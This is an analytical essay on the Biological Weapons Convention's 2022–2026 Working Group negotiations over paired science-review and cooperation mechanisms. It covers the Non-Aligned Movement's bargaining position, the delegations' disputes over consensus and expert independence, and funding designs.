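# The Non-Aligned Movement and the linked science and cooperation mechanisms of the Biological Weapons Convention

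## The treaty's two promises and the states that bargain over them

Most of the world's governments have renounced germ and toxin weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The convention was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

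Since 2022 the parties have been negotiating two new bodies. The science mechanism would review science and technology and advise the parties, and the cooperation mechanism would support peaceful cooperation in biology. Developing countries, most of which coordinate in a group named after the Non-Aligned Movement, have cared most about cooperation. The parties are unlikely to adopt either body without the other.

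Under Article I, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Whether an agent or toxin counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, that the ban covers agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. For example, a party may keep anthrax bacteria for vaccine research but not for a weapons programme.

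The parties have very few formal means of telling the two apart. They have no inspectors, and talks on a legally binding protocol, which would have added verification and cooperation measures, collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. They do have the Implementation Support Unit, a Geneva office they set up after their 2006 conference. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the unit provides administrative support for meetings and helps with carrying out the Convention, bringing in new members and exchanging confidence-building measures (the reports in which governments describe their own biological activities).

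A plan to expand the unit from three staff to five failed on the last day of the 2011 conference because a few European governments would not support the budget. The unit still had three staff in 2021, and in 2022 the parties agreed to add one post for five years. In a message of 7 December 2026, carried in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, and any way to verify compliance.

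### One shipment, two articles

Under Article III a party promises not to transfer biological weapons to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce anyone to make or acquire them. Under Article X the parties promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and each has a right to take part. They also promise to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development.

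A public laboratory might order a fermenter, the steel tank in which vaccine makers grow bacteria, from a company abroad and tell the exporting government that the tank is for making vaccine. If that is true, the sale is the kind of exchange Article X is meant to promote, and a government that refuses the export licence has arguably hampered a fellow party's development. If the laboratory means to grow anthrax for a weapon, a government that approves the sale has helped it do so, which Article III is meant to prevent.

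The tank is the same in both cases. Because the ban depends on purpose, the treaty has no list of forbidden goods to check it against, and there are no inspectors. The exporting government has to guess the buyer's intentions and decide alone. A wrong refusal deprives the buyer of a vaccine plant, while a wrong approval could lead to deaths anywhere, so states that mostly sell such equipment and states that mostly buy it judge the risk differently.

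Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on Convention meetings under the name CBW Events, calls Article X "a key bargain" in *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Under this bargain, states give up the weapons and accept controls, and in return the controls must not get in the way of peaceful biology. The article caused little trouble while diplomats were drafting the treaty but has caused a great deal since. Revill and colleagues distinguish the complaint that the "haves" have done too little to help the "have-nots" from the complaint that refusing an export licence can itself violate Article X. Donors can partly address the first complaint with money and training, but not the second, because it concerns who gets to decide.

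The tension affects even the choice of single phrases. In August 2026 delegates argued over whether to add "including inter alia Article X" to a sentence asking governments to keep their transfer rules consistent with the Convention. The American delegate objected that naming Article X but not Article III or Article VII, which covers help for a party endangered by a violation, would unbalance the text. Iran's delegate replied that the sentence belonged to a section on cooperation, so Article X was the right one to name. The exchange appears in a United Nations machine transcript of the session's last day.

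### Why a look at science every five years seemed too slow

The Convention already provides for a science review on paper. Article XII calls for a conference on how the treaty is working, which must "take into account any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to it. The article requires only one such conference, five years after entry into force, but the parties have held them regularly since 1980. These Review Conferences now make the Convention's main decisions.

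Revill and colleagues, drawing partly on their own attendance at the meetings, found that the parties had never really carried out a systematic, in-depth review of the science. A background paper on new developments usually circulates beforehand, but few governments contribute to it (in 2001 the contributors were Bulgaria, South Africa, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States), and delegates have discussed it little.

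Annual expert meetings between the conferences did not solve the problem. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) report faults identified by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The parties fixed the topics for five years in advance, non-specialists took up too much of the discussion, and states that had asked specific questions did not get answers. The parties also could not agree on any conclusions from the most recent round of meetings.

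Meanwhile, the number of countries whose researchers published academic articles on biotechnology rose from 31 in 1990 to 113 in 2018. As a result, the field could be misused in more places, and more governments have a stake in Article X. Opening the August 2026 session, the Brazilian chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, cited recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature and warned that capabilities might advance faster than governments' ability to understand and govern them. He also pointed out, as Guthrie (2026) records in *WG9*, that if the 2027 Review Conference merely started a new process, the results might have to wait until the following conference in 2032.

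Support for systematic science review has come from non-aligned states as well as Western ones. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli surveyed all 183 governments then party to the Convention, and 39 of the 42 that replied wanted a systematic review mechanism. Eighteen of the 42 were non-aligned, so at least 15 of those 18 must have been in favour. Governments that answer such a survey are probably keener than the rest, and the researchers say that their sample is not statistically representative. Still, the answers do not suggest that non-aligned states are hostile to science review as such.

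### Three regional groups and a group of one

Delegations coordinate in three traditional groups: the Western Group, the Eastern European Group, and the Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States. The main offices rotate among them. The non-aligned group gave up its turn to preside over the 2022 Review Conference, which an Italian ambassador chaired instead, but kept the right to preside over the next one, due in 2027.

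The Non-Aligned Movement is an association of mostly developing countries that formed during the Cold War outside both blocs. The words "and Other States" in the group's title cover countries such as China, Brazil and Mexico, which work with the group but do not belong to the Movement. China is therefore part of the group at Convention meetings, but it also submits its own papers and has its own projects. One project is the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a model for scientists' codes of conduct. In August 2026, Chinese delegates were defending the guidelines against an American proposal to delete any mention of them.

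China is often closer to Russia than to much of its own group on the largest question, what a stronger Convention should look like. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, name China, Iran and Russia as the dominant voices for the traditional answer, a single legally binding agreement, but the three want different things from it. Iran's main concern is technology transfer, and its main target is sanctions. China would start by revisiting the protocol work of the 1990s. Russia wants agreed definitions and lists of pathogens and equipment, which most Western states reject because the ban depends on their intended purpose.

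The non-aligned group is the largest of the three and, Revill and colleagues suggest, arguably the most politically mixed. Its joint papers can make it look more united than it is. Malawi and the Philippines joined Georgia and Norway in writing a paper on cooperation. India worked with Norway in August 2026 to broker language on obstacles to cooperation, and Pakistan ran the small-group talks on the science mechanism. When delegations argued over naming Article X, Cuba sided with Iran, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo seemed to prefer a plain reference to the Convention. Guthrie reports in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft under discussion. Iran and Russia were the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, and only Iran belongs to the non-aligned group.

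Russia no longer belongs to any of the three groups. At the 2022 conference it left the Eastern European Group and announced a new regional group with itself as the only member. The official record, the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), refers only to "one State Party", but Guthrie's *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) identifies it as Russia. The parties noted that the new group would function on the same footing as the others. Russia can therefore argue for its own share of any posts or seats that the parties allocate by regional group.

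### Consensus and the 2022 mandate

In practice, a decision under the Convention passes only if no party objects. The Review Conference's rules allow a vote once every effort at consensus has failed, but the president must first wait 48 hours, and efforts at consensus usually continue until the final day. As of 2021, the parties had never held a vote. They set up the Working Group in 2022 and explicitly required it to decide by consensus.

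According to Guthrie, delegations can reach consensus as long as each one thinks the good in a text outweighs the bad. This makes packages of proposals attractive, because a government that is lukewarm about one proposal can withhold its consent until another that it wants is moving at the same speed.

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity that year. Delegates could not agree on the usual declaration reviewing the treaty article by article, so they adopted a shorter set of decisions through what Guthrie calls "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral" (*The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections*, CBW Events, 2023).

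Much of what they deferred went to the Working Group, which is open to all parties. It received seven topics and 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026, 60 in all. In March 2023 it divided them up as follows, according to Littlewood and Lentzos:

| Subject | Days planned |
| --- | --- |
| International cooperation and assistance under Article X | 8 |
| Scientific and technological developments | 8 |
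| Confidence-building and transparency | 5 |
| Compliance and verification | 10 |
| National implementation | 5 |
| Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII | 7 |
| Organisation, institutions and finance | 4 |
| The cooperation mechanism | 2 |
| The science mechanism | 2 |
| Issues common to all topics | 4 |
| Leftover work and the report | 5 |

The first seven rows are the seven topics. Cooperation and science each appear twice, as a general topic and as a body to set up, and together they take a third of the time. States later disputed whether the two bodies could go ahead before the rest was finished.

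The parties had urged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. Its last scheduled session, on 7–11 December 2026, uses its five remaining meeting days. Even a complete report would only be a recommendation. The Working Group would have to adopt it by consensus, and then a Review Conference, or a special conference called earlier, would have to act on it.

The Article X bargain also applies to the whole mandate. Everything the Working Group proposes, including on verification, should be designed so that it "supports international cooperation, scientific research and economic and technological development".

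### Paragraphs 18 and 19

The decisions on the two bodies are in two short paragraphs of the United Nations document, paragraph 18 on cooperation and paragraph 19 on science. Guthrie's scene-setting reports for the August 2025 and August 2026 sessions reverse them, but his later reports from August 2025 and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quote them correctly.

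Both paragraphs open with the same words: the Conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism". Both close with the same sentence, which leaves it to the Working Group to make "appropriate recommendations" so that the parties can set the body up. This is a good deal weaker than a decision to create anything. The differences lie in between:

- In paragraph 18 the mechanism is "open to all States Parties", and its job is to "facilitate and support the full implementation" of cooperation and assistance under Article X.
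- In paragraph 19 the mechanism is "to review and assess scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention" and to give the parties "relevant advice".

The parties guaranteed every state a place in the cooperation mechanism but left the membership of the science mechanism undecided, so it could still be a small board of experts. They tied cooperation to Article X, and the phrase "full implementation" suits those who think that article has so far been only partly fulfilled. They named no article for science, not even Article XII. Neither paragraph mentions budgets, staff, deadlines or export licences. Guthrie watched drafters remove detail from the science text in the conference's last week as they looked for wording that nobody would block.

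No clause makes one body conditional on the other. A lawyer could conclude from paragraph 19 alone that the parties were free to create the science mechanism first and return to cooperation later. But any party that wanted cooperation could block this by objecting.

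## Why support for science review was tied to cooperation

Non-aligned states had sought a similar trade in the protocol talks of the 1990s. Western governments mainly wanted declarations and visits that could help expose a hidden weapons programme. Many non-aligned governments also wanted verification, but they wanted something in return for opening their laboratories and factories. One of their requests was a Cooperation Committee, a standing body inside the new treaty organisation that would promote the peaceful exchange promised in Article X. The chair's 2001 draft included such a committee, but the talks collapsed and the protocol was never adopted.

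The non-aligned group repeatedly asked for an Article X mechanism but got smaller measures. In 2011 the parties set up a database to match offers of help with requests. Several governments consider it underused and Iran has called it "inefficient", according to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024). In 2022 the parties added a post to the support unit, but cooperation is only part of that job. Governments that asked for a cooperation committee therefore have some reason to be wary of promises that it will come later.

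### What each side could withhold

Most Western states put the security side of the Convention first and see a science body chiefly as a way to notice new dangers in time. Guthrie writes that states seeking faster economic development see access to peaceful biology as a key justification for spending scarce government resources on the Convention. Either group can block the body the other prefers.

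If the parties adopted the science body first, non-aligned states would lose their main leverage, and Western governments, having secured their own priority, could let the cooperation talks stall. If cooperation went first, donors would have a new body asking them for money while any single delegation could keep amending the science text for years. Adopting both in one decision addresses both concerns.

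Governments seldom put such fears on record, so this account is based more on their incentives than on their statements. The non-aligned states' worry looks better founded than the other. A science committee can work once it has experts and a modest budget, but a cooperation body is worth little unless donors keep paying after the decision, when non-aligned states can no longer press them by withholding support for science review.

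### What governments have said

Guthrie has repeatedly argued since August 2024 that states will not approve either body without the other. Governments are less blunt in their own papers, and they don't divide neatly into a Western camp for science and a non-aligned camp for cooperation.

At the August 2023 session, governments submitted at least 13 working papers on cooperation, including one from China (WP.14). According to CBW Events, delegates referred most often to those from ASEAN (the association of South-East Asian states), from Pakistan, and from the United States with several partners. The papers they cited most on the design of a science mechanism came from the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran. The European Union submitted papers on both subjects in December 2024, and Russia proposed principles for both mechanisms in August 2025.

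Joint statements in August 2025 also covered both science review and cooperation. Uganda spoke for the non-aligned group in the cooperation debate and included a section on science. South Africa spoke for the African Group in both debates, and China spoke for Brazil, Pakistan and itself in the science debate. Delegations focused on security stressed new threats and those focused on development stressed the benefits for cooperation, but Guthrie noticed that neither side criticised the other's emphasis. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, but they suggest that the non-aligned group did not regard science review purely as a bargaining chip, since it would then have had little need to discuss what the review was for.

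China also still wants a legally binding protocol, and in its November 2025 arms control policy paper it called for one with an effective verification mechanism. Iran wants the cooperation body to deal with sanctions and refused export licences.

The case for Guthrie's reading therefore rests on what delegations do. They have reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two bodies match. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) suggests that the way the chair planned the February 2026 session around the two texts reflected some delegates' belief that the bodies need equal prominence. Every plan put forward since 2024 has had the parties adopt the two together, so nobody knows what would happen if the science body came up for decision alone.

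### How the 2022 conference got its two paragraphs

According to CBW Events, agreement on some form of mechanism to improve the implementation of Article X was key to reaching consensus at the 2022 Review Conference. Supporters of science review also got their paragraph, but only after drafters had removed most of its content.

Guthrie blames Iran for part of the weakening, writing that it used consensus-blocking tactics to water down provisions considerably at both the 2016 and 2022 conferences. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided in 2022, gave a more hopeful account in August 2024. He recalled that delegates, coming out of the worst pandemic in a century, had shared a sense of urgency and had deliberately given the two mechanisms a special place in the final document.

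The Working Group had to fill in what both paragraphs left out. By December 2024, delegations regarded the science mechanism as the more mature proposal, while Guthrie judged the cooperation arrangements to be much less developed. Because the two were linked, the science text had to wait for the cooperation text.

### The plan for a Special Conference in 2025

In August 2024 Bencini argued that the parties should adopt the science and cooperation mechanisms at a Special Conference in 2025, the Convention's fiftieth anniversary year, and keep negotiating the harder subjects. He and others called this an "early harvest".

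Ambassador Meyer, who had just taken over as chair, made establishing the two mechanisms his main project. He presented his version at a retreat in Montreux that November. Both mechanisms would start with provisional mandates, and their work would inform the talks on all other issues, especially verification. On 8 December he issued a draft decision with terms of reference for each. A simple majority of the parties can call a Special Conference, but by long practice the conference would have needed consensus to decide anything, so Meyer wanted the Working Group to agree on the text first.

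Iran had doubts about separating the two mechanisms from the larger negotiation. On 10 December its delegate said that no agreement should be final until all aspects of the mandate were settled, adding, "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." But Russia stopped the plan on the evening of 12 December, when its delegation argued in a closed meeting that paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions applied to the paragraphs on the two mechanisms. The next morning, Meyer said delegations were now being told to finish every item on the agenda before the mechanisms could begin.

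Meyer's plan kept science and cooperation tied together, since the parties would have adopted both bodies on the same day. But Russia's interpretation also tied both bodies to the five other topics, including verification, on which the parties had been stuck since 2001.

Meyer told the plenary that at this rate the mechanisms would "at best" be "born old", and said twice that developing countries would suffer most from the delay. Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings since 2006, called it the most furious speech he had seen in international diplomacy. Nearly 40 interventions followed, many expressing regret. Bencini, who had presided over the adoption of the disputed text, rejected Russia's interpretation of it. France said it had prepared a declaration for states that wanted to call a Special Conference anyway. The session closed without adopting even a procedural report.

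Thirty-nine states then set out their own interpretation of the mandate in working paper WP.21, *On a Special Conference and the ICA and S&T mechanisms*, submitted to the annual meeting of the parties. The dispute was mainly about how much the 2022 conference had already decided. In August 2025, delegates who wanted to move ahead argued that the words "decides to develop" had settled the matter for the two mechanisms, unlike the seven topics that the Working Group was only to examine.

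CBW Events lists all 39 sponsors of WP.21. They include 26 of the EU's 27 members, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but only one member of the Non-Aligned Movement, Timor-Leste. The Convention had 187 parties at the time, so a request for a Special Conference needed the support of 94. WP.21 was not itself such a request, and its 39 sponsors were far too few to show that a majority would make one.

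We should probably not conclude that the non-aligned states sided with Russia. None of Russia's usual allies, including its partners in the BRICS group of large emerging economies, publicly endorsed what it had done. Many governments that hadn't signed may have supported the plan but disliked appearing on a mainly Western list, or doubted that a Special Conference could succeed against Russian opposition. Their silence is consistent with both explanations and did little to help either side.

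### From a pair to a single package

When the Working Group met again in August 2025, Meyer asked delegates to name the one or two issues they most needed to resolve. The most common answer was establishing the two mechanisms. Some delegations now suggested a three-part decision that would add a new working group on compliance and verification. Others preferred to adopt the two mechanisms early and use the time saved to prepare properly for the verification talks. Iran insisted that the parties deal equally with all elements of the mandate.

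Guthrie found it hard to say what equal treatment of the topics would mean. Nobody had proposed a separate working group on confidence-building, for example, so the topics were bound to get different amounts of attention. He suggested including something on each topic in the package. He had earlier compared Iran's approach to assembling a whole car before testing the engine. In his view, the parties could have tried out the two bodies, found their faults and then used the bodies to help with the rest.

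Iran's position has much the same logic as tying cooperation to science. If the parties take the popular items first, they have less reason to keep working on the unpopular ones. But extending the argument to seven topics gives every delegation many more places to object and leaves no date by which anyone can expect a result.

By December 2025 the wider tie had largely prevailed. The chair's draft was a single document with three annexes, covering the seven topics, the cooperation mechanism and the science mechanism. Delegates worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, which had been Iran's position a year earlier. They read the annexes in order and spent almost all of the last day on cooperation. They stopped on page 21 of 29, before reaching the science annex, with about half of the text agreed.

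Russia spoke more often than any other delegation that week. Guthrie could not tell whether it cared about the quality of the text or was using up the time. He wrote that Iran repeatedly proposed amendments reflecting positions that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions. At Canada's suggestion, Meyer began to refuse any amendment that only one delegation backed, telling delegations that consensus in this meeting was not a veto.

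The parties added a session in February 2026 to keep the talks moving, using days taken from the session planned for August. Meyer scheduled the science annex ahead of the remaining work on cooperation this time, but delegations still disagreed about the larger package. The United States wanted the future verification talks to concentrate on Articles I and II, which cover the ban itself and the destruction of existing stocks. Many delegations resisted, some because they wanted verification to extend to Article X. Late in the week Russia suggested that the meeting was only a "first reading" of the text, but Meyer firmly rejected this view, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026).

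In the months before the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on a good deal of wording in informal meetings, and Meyer expected the plenary to confirm it quickly. When the session opened, one delegation objected to the first paragraph, and others objected to more of the text. Meyer ended the meeting early and asked delegates to consider whether they wanted "to be serious". The next morning he announced that 90.6 per cent of the text had formal agreement. At the close of the session, the support unit put the agreed share at 93.5 per cent, but that figure included text with only informal agreement, so the two figures cannot be compared to measure the week's progress.

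The percentages of agreed text also don't measure how close the parties are to a deal. All the agreed paragraphs are provisional, and any government may abandon them if the whole document fails. The few per cent not yet agreed includes some of the hardest material. Delegations were so far apart on sanctions, the use of consensus in the new bodies, and the powers of the annual meeting of the parties that Meyer had taken these subjects out of the plenary.

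Progress on the two bodies also remained uneven. On the last day, delegates agreed on the paragraph about topics for science review and on three paragraphs about the composition of its expert committee. The small group on the cooperation fund had nothing specific to report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

### Are the non-aligned states the obstacle?

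The charge has some merit. Non-aligned states made progress on science conditional on progress on cooperation, and the text on cooperation has advanced more slowly. Iran, one of the two main objectors, belongs to their group. But donors are also partly responsible for the slow pace, because they too have firm instructions, in their case about money.

The charge is hard to apply to the whole group, because several of its members have helped to lead the work. Officials from Uganda and Panama helped to lead the consultations on the science mechanism. In February 2026 Husham Ahmed, a Pakistani diplomat, ran small groups on several disputes at once and presented one compromise as leaving everyone "equally unhappy". Hope Reyes of the Philippines worked with a Canadian colleague on the cooperation mechanism. In August South Africa joined Canada in looking for a solution on the fund, and a Peruvian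 facilitator brokered the last paragraph on confidence-building measures. Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to consider that paragraph, and Meyer remarked on the rare agreement between them.

Russia's position is more puzzling, because it officially wants a science body. In September 2026 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia favoured a mechanism under the Convention to assess scientific achievements in biology and examine related research, according to *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In the same address he accused unnamed countries of conducting military biological activities abroad under the pretext of peaceful cooperation. Russia may therefore hope for a body that would look into its accusations, rather than the advisory panel that most delegations have in mind. Guthrie considers Iran's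 objections substantive, but thought Russia was using procedure to prevent discussion of substance. He also cautions that outsiders have little idea what either government wants internally.

The two may be drawing closer. Their ministers met a week before the August 2026 session and promised to cooperate more fully in several forums, including the Convention.

More recent difficulties have come from the United States, which signed WP.21 in 2024. Nothing in the record suggests that it now opposes the two bodies themselves. In August 2026, however, it questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures and opposed letting donors that are not parties to the Convention, such as the EU, pay into the cooperation fund. It was also the only delegation that declined to join a consensus on how to reflect geography and gender in selecting the science experts. CBW Events describes the US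 position on donors as an apparent change of national policy. It is therefore no longer very accurate to describe non-aligned states as holding up science review while Western states wait to adopt it.

### The last scheduled session

On his last working day in Geneva, in August 2026, Bencini said he was still optimistic but warned that the process might "implode" without an agreement in December. He said the parties would then be back where they were in 2021, before they had agreed to negotiate.

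Some delegates had begun to talk privately about taking the work elsewhere. Guthrie thinks the obvious candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Governments could attach science advice to it to help investigate alleged attacks. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so they would not have to balance a science body against a cooperation body. Non-aligned states would be worse off, since the science advice might go ahead without a cooperation body in return. They have less to gain by holding out as this alternative becomes more credible.

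Neither body existed when the final session opened on 7 December 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported Secretary-General Guterres's appeal that morning for urgent action, but early coverage did not mention a deal. The August talks had benefited from small meeting rooms one floor below the main hall, where facilitators could work on separate disputes. In December the parties returned to the Tempus Building, a temporary structure with few places for a quiet conversation. UNODA's published timetable gave them six hours a day there for five days.

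## How the two bodies were built to match, and who pays

Each mechanism would have a large group open to every party and a small group that does most of the work. Delegates have revised the details many times. The newest version in CBW Events' online document list, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, is Rev.7 of 27 August 2026. The table shows the design in the draft the chair sent to the BWC Working Group on 1 October 2025, with the main changes delegates agreed in February and August 2026.

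| | Cooperation mechanism | Science mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large group | Advisory Group: all parties, up to one day a year | Review Group: one expert per party, four days a year |
| Small group | Steering Group: 20 states, up to four days a year | Reporting Committee: up to 25 independent experts, six days a year |
| Main task | Choose and oversee projects | Assess new science and advise the parties |
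| Reporting | Yearly, to the annual meeting of the parties | Yearly to the parties, with a five-year compilation for the Review Conference |
| Money | Assessed contributions for the Steering Group's meeting; donations for projects | Assessed contributions for meetings and committee members' costs; a mix for temporary groups |

The size of the Steering Group may have changed since October 2025. In August 2026, the Emirati delegate spoke of 20 states and the Australian delegate spoke of 25.

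The two bodies have similar designs, but their funding is not equally secure. The science mechanism would be funded from the assessed contributions that every state party pays to the Convention. Those contributions would also cover the annual meeting of the cooperation mechanism's Steering Group, but the training and equipment that developing countries want would depend on donations.

### A training request

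Suppose a public laboratory wants its staff trained to identify anthrax. Under the October 2025 draft, its government would have to apply on its behalf, submitting a proposal with objectives, a timetable and a budget. The support unit would advise on the design and ask other international organisations and funders whether anyone was already paying for the same training.

The Steering Group would then judge the request by criteria it had written itself. A member whose own country had applied should stay out of the discussion of that request. The group would put the projects it favoured into a single programme and meet at least 30 days before the annual meeting of the parties. There, all the parties would sit as the Advisory Group, which could approve the programme only as a whole. (The Advisory Group would also discuss obstacles to cooperation, and delegations disagree about whether these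 include refused export licences.)

Approving all projects together stops delegations from blocking individual ones, but a disagreement over one laboratory could delay everyone else's training. How easily that could happen depends on the decision rule, which is still in dispute. In the October draft, the Steering Group "will conduct its work by consensus" in one place and "will make every effort" to do so in another. Only the second version leaves room for a vote. Delegations also disagree about whether the annual meeting should be able to make substantive decisions between Review Conferences.

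If the programme were approved, the UN disarmament office would sign an agreement with the laboratory's government on practical matters such as visas and customs duties. The government would pay its share of the cost, the support unit would release the money, and the government would file a final report in the Article X database.

### A question about a new technology

During the August 2026 session, Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security briefed delegates on mirror biology, which concerns hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Suppose several governments wanted to know whether anyone could make a weapon from such an organism.

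The Review Conference would set broad themes, and governments or the experts themselves could propose specific topics. The Review Group would discuss mirror biology at its four-day meeting and write a general review. Over two three-day meetings, the Reporting Committee would use that review to write a report with findings and recommendations. If the question needed deeper study, a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outside specialists, could do it.

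Governments nearly had to wait up to five years for the committee's science advice. On 18 August 2026, in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, Russia argued that the committee's reports should go to the Review Conference, because Article XII assigns the review of science to that conference. The British delegate replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value" of the advice. Panama's delegate said governments should not wait five years for science advice, since they would not wait that long to approve projects under the cooperation mechanism.

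Iran wanted the committee to report through the Review Group, where every party can have an expert. Germany's delegate pointed out that if the committee met after the Review Group, the group might have no chance to consider the report before the Review Conference. The next day a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise, under which the Review Group reports to the parties every year and the Review Conference gets a five-year compilation. Governments would get timely advice, but it would pass through a body of as many as 189 nominees, who could slow it down or soften it.

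### Where the matching works and where it doesn't

Matching the two bodies has made some of the drafting easier. On the morning of 18 August, Iran proposed reordering the decision on the cooperation mechanism to follow the one on the science mechanism, and nobody objected. France suggested dealing with the decision rules of the two bodies together because they were so similar. Panama's argument about annual reports worked because delegates already accepted annual decisions on cooperation projects. But a dispute over a shared rule holds up both bodies, as the dispute over consensus has done.

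The members of the two small groups also have different roles, though the groups are similar in size. The Steering Group divides up money, so it makes sense for its members to speak for their governments. Members of the Reporting Committee are supposed to give their own scientific judgement. According to CBW Events, delegates agreed on this principle long ago but still disagree about how to protect it.

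One proposed safeguard is for each expert to declare any activity that could affect their impartiality. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph containing this proposal. Its delegate argued that a government takes responsibility for the expert it nominates, and that others could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. The French delegate feared that without a clear rule on independence, the committee would repeat the national positions that diplomats already present in plenary. Meyer kept asking whether the parties should blame the scientist or the nominating government if a scientist hid shares in a biotechnology company.

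Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, answered that such declarations are routine in science and are not meant to punish anyone. Australia and the United States added that a conflict of interest need not disqualify an expert, as long as others know about it. India proposed making the declarations voluntary, but Panama thought this could undermine the mechanism.

Poland's delegate offered the most useful evidence, because it came from a working body with the same problem. The scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, has a stronger rule that even lets members report a colleague's possible conflict of interest. The delegate had not seen any state abuse the rule to attack a member's impartiality. This is one diplomat's experience, but it counts against Russia's prediction. The parties left the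 question open.

Delegations had a similar argument in February 2026 about how to replace experts who leave early. Some wanted the nominating government to choose the replacement, while many others wanted the chair of the science mechanism to choose, so that experts would not look like government representatives. In August they settled on an informal meeting of the parties, which would avoid the cost of a formal one.

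### Whose scientists, and whose questions

With 25 seats for 189 parties, most countries would have no expert on the Reporting Committee at any given time. The October draft called for members with strong publications, distinctions and international experience. These criteria tend to favour scientists from countries with well-funded universities, so developing countries have good reason to want a firm rule on geography as well.

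Niger proposed that membership be described as "reflecting equitable geographical representation" rather than "with due reflection of" it. Its delegate said the older wording promised only a best effort, and Niger wanted an actual result. South Africa, Algeria, Panama and Thailand supported the change to "representation". At the closing meeting, which the United Nations recorded, Uganda's delegate pointed to the country's many disease outbreaks and objected to experts discussing such outbreaks without Ugandans or others from the region. Panama's delegate said vulnerabilities in Latin America differ from those in Africa or Europe.

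The United States wanted to remove the references to geography and gender, and gave no reason in the exchange on 18 August. The draft already requires relevant expertise, and knowledge of how outbreaks unfold in places with few laboratories is itself useful to a committee on biological risks. Both points weaken a possible argument that the committee's scientists should be chosen for expertise alone.

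Money also affects who can take part. The parties agreed in February to pay the costs of Reporting Committee members from assessed contributions. The October draft doesn't provide this for the larger Review Group, though it did allow experts to join that group's annual meeting online. In August delegates agreed on a Russian proposal for both groups to meet in person in Geneva, which could leave poorer countries unable to send the experts they have the right to nominate. The Convention's sponsorship programme might help, as it brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August session with money from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the EU.

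The October draft would have the scientific committee adopt its report by consensus and include any minority view. If 24 members thought mirror organisms were a serious danger and one did not, the dissenter could have the disagreement printed but might also be able to block the whole report. Dropping the consensus requirement would prevent this, but some developing countries might worry that a majority report could be used to justify restricting technology they want to use. In February, according to CBW Events, many of the delegations that wanted consensus reports could accept texts that set out the experts' differences. Such texts seem a reasonable way to meet both concerns, as long as no member can stop publication.

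Delegations also disagreed about who may create temporary working groups. In the October draft, the chair of the science mechanism could propose one, and it would go ahead if no party objected in writing and enough money was available. Some governments wanted to leave the decision to the Review Conference. Others wanted the annual meeting to decide, because a wait of up to five years could make the advice useless. In August delegates agreed that the groups "may be established for a specific time", but had still not settled the powers of the annual meeting.

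How these groups are funded could also matter to developing countries. The parties agreed that both assessed and voluntary contributions could be used. If most of the money were voluntary, donors could have a good deal of influence over which questions the groups studied. For example, a group on engineered viruses might get funding sooner than one on cheap diagnostic tests.

### Who pays for cooperation

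India's delegate reminded the August session that talks on the cooperation fund had begun with assessed contributions. Delegates then moved to voluntary ones in search of consensus. This was a large concession, because assessed contributions would have required every party to pay a share and given the fund a regular income. Assessed funding would also fit the wording of Article X, which makes cooperation an obligation.

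Governments that expect to pay the most have a reason to prefer voluntary funding, since it lets them decide how much to give. They could also point out that states do not always pay what they owe. The October draft proposes payment plans for parties that have failed to meet their financial commitments for three or more years in a row. Unlike a government that gives nothing to a voluntary fund, though, a party in arrears still owes the money.

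As a partial remedy, the draft would have the Review Conference set a target for the fund and its president hold a pledging conference. A government could also choose to base its donation on its share of the UN budget. Campaigners and other governments could then press it to give that amount, but nobody could require it to pay.

The draft also encourages recipients to pay part of a project's cost: 5 per cent for least developed countries and small island developing states, and 10 per cent for others. For a $200,000 training course, that is $10,000 or $20,000. A government could provide up to half of its share in goods or services, such as the use of a building, but would have to deliver the whole share before the fund released any money.

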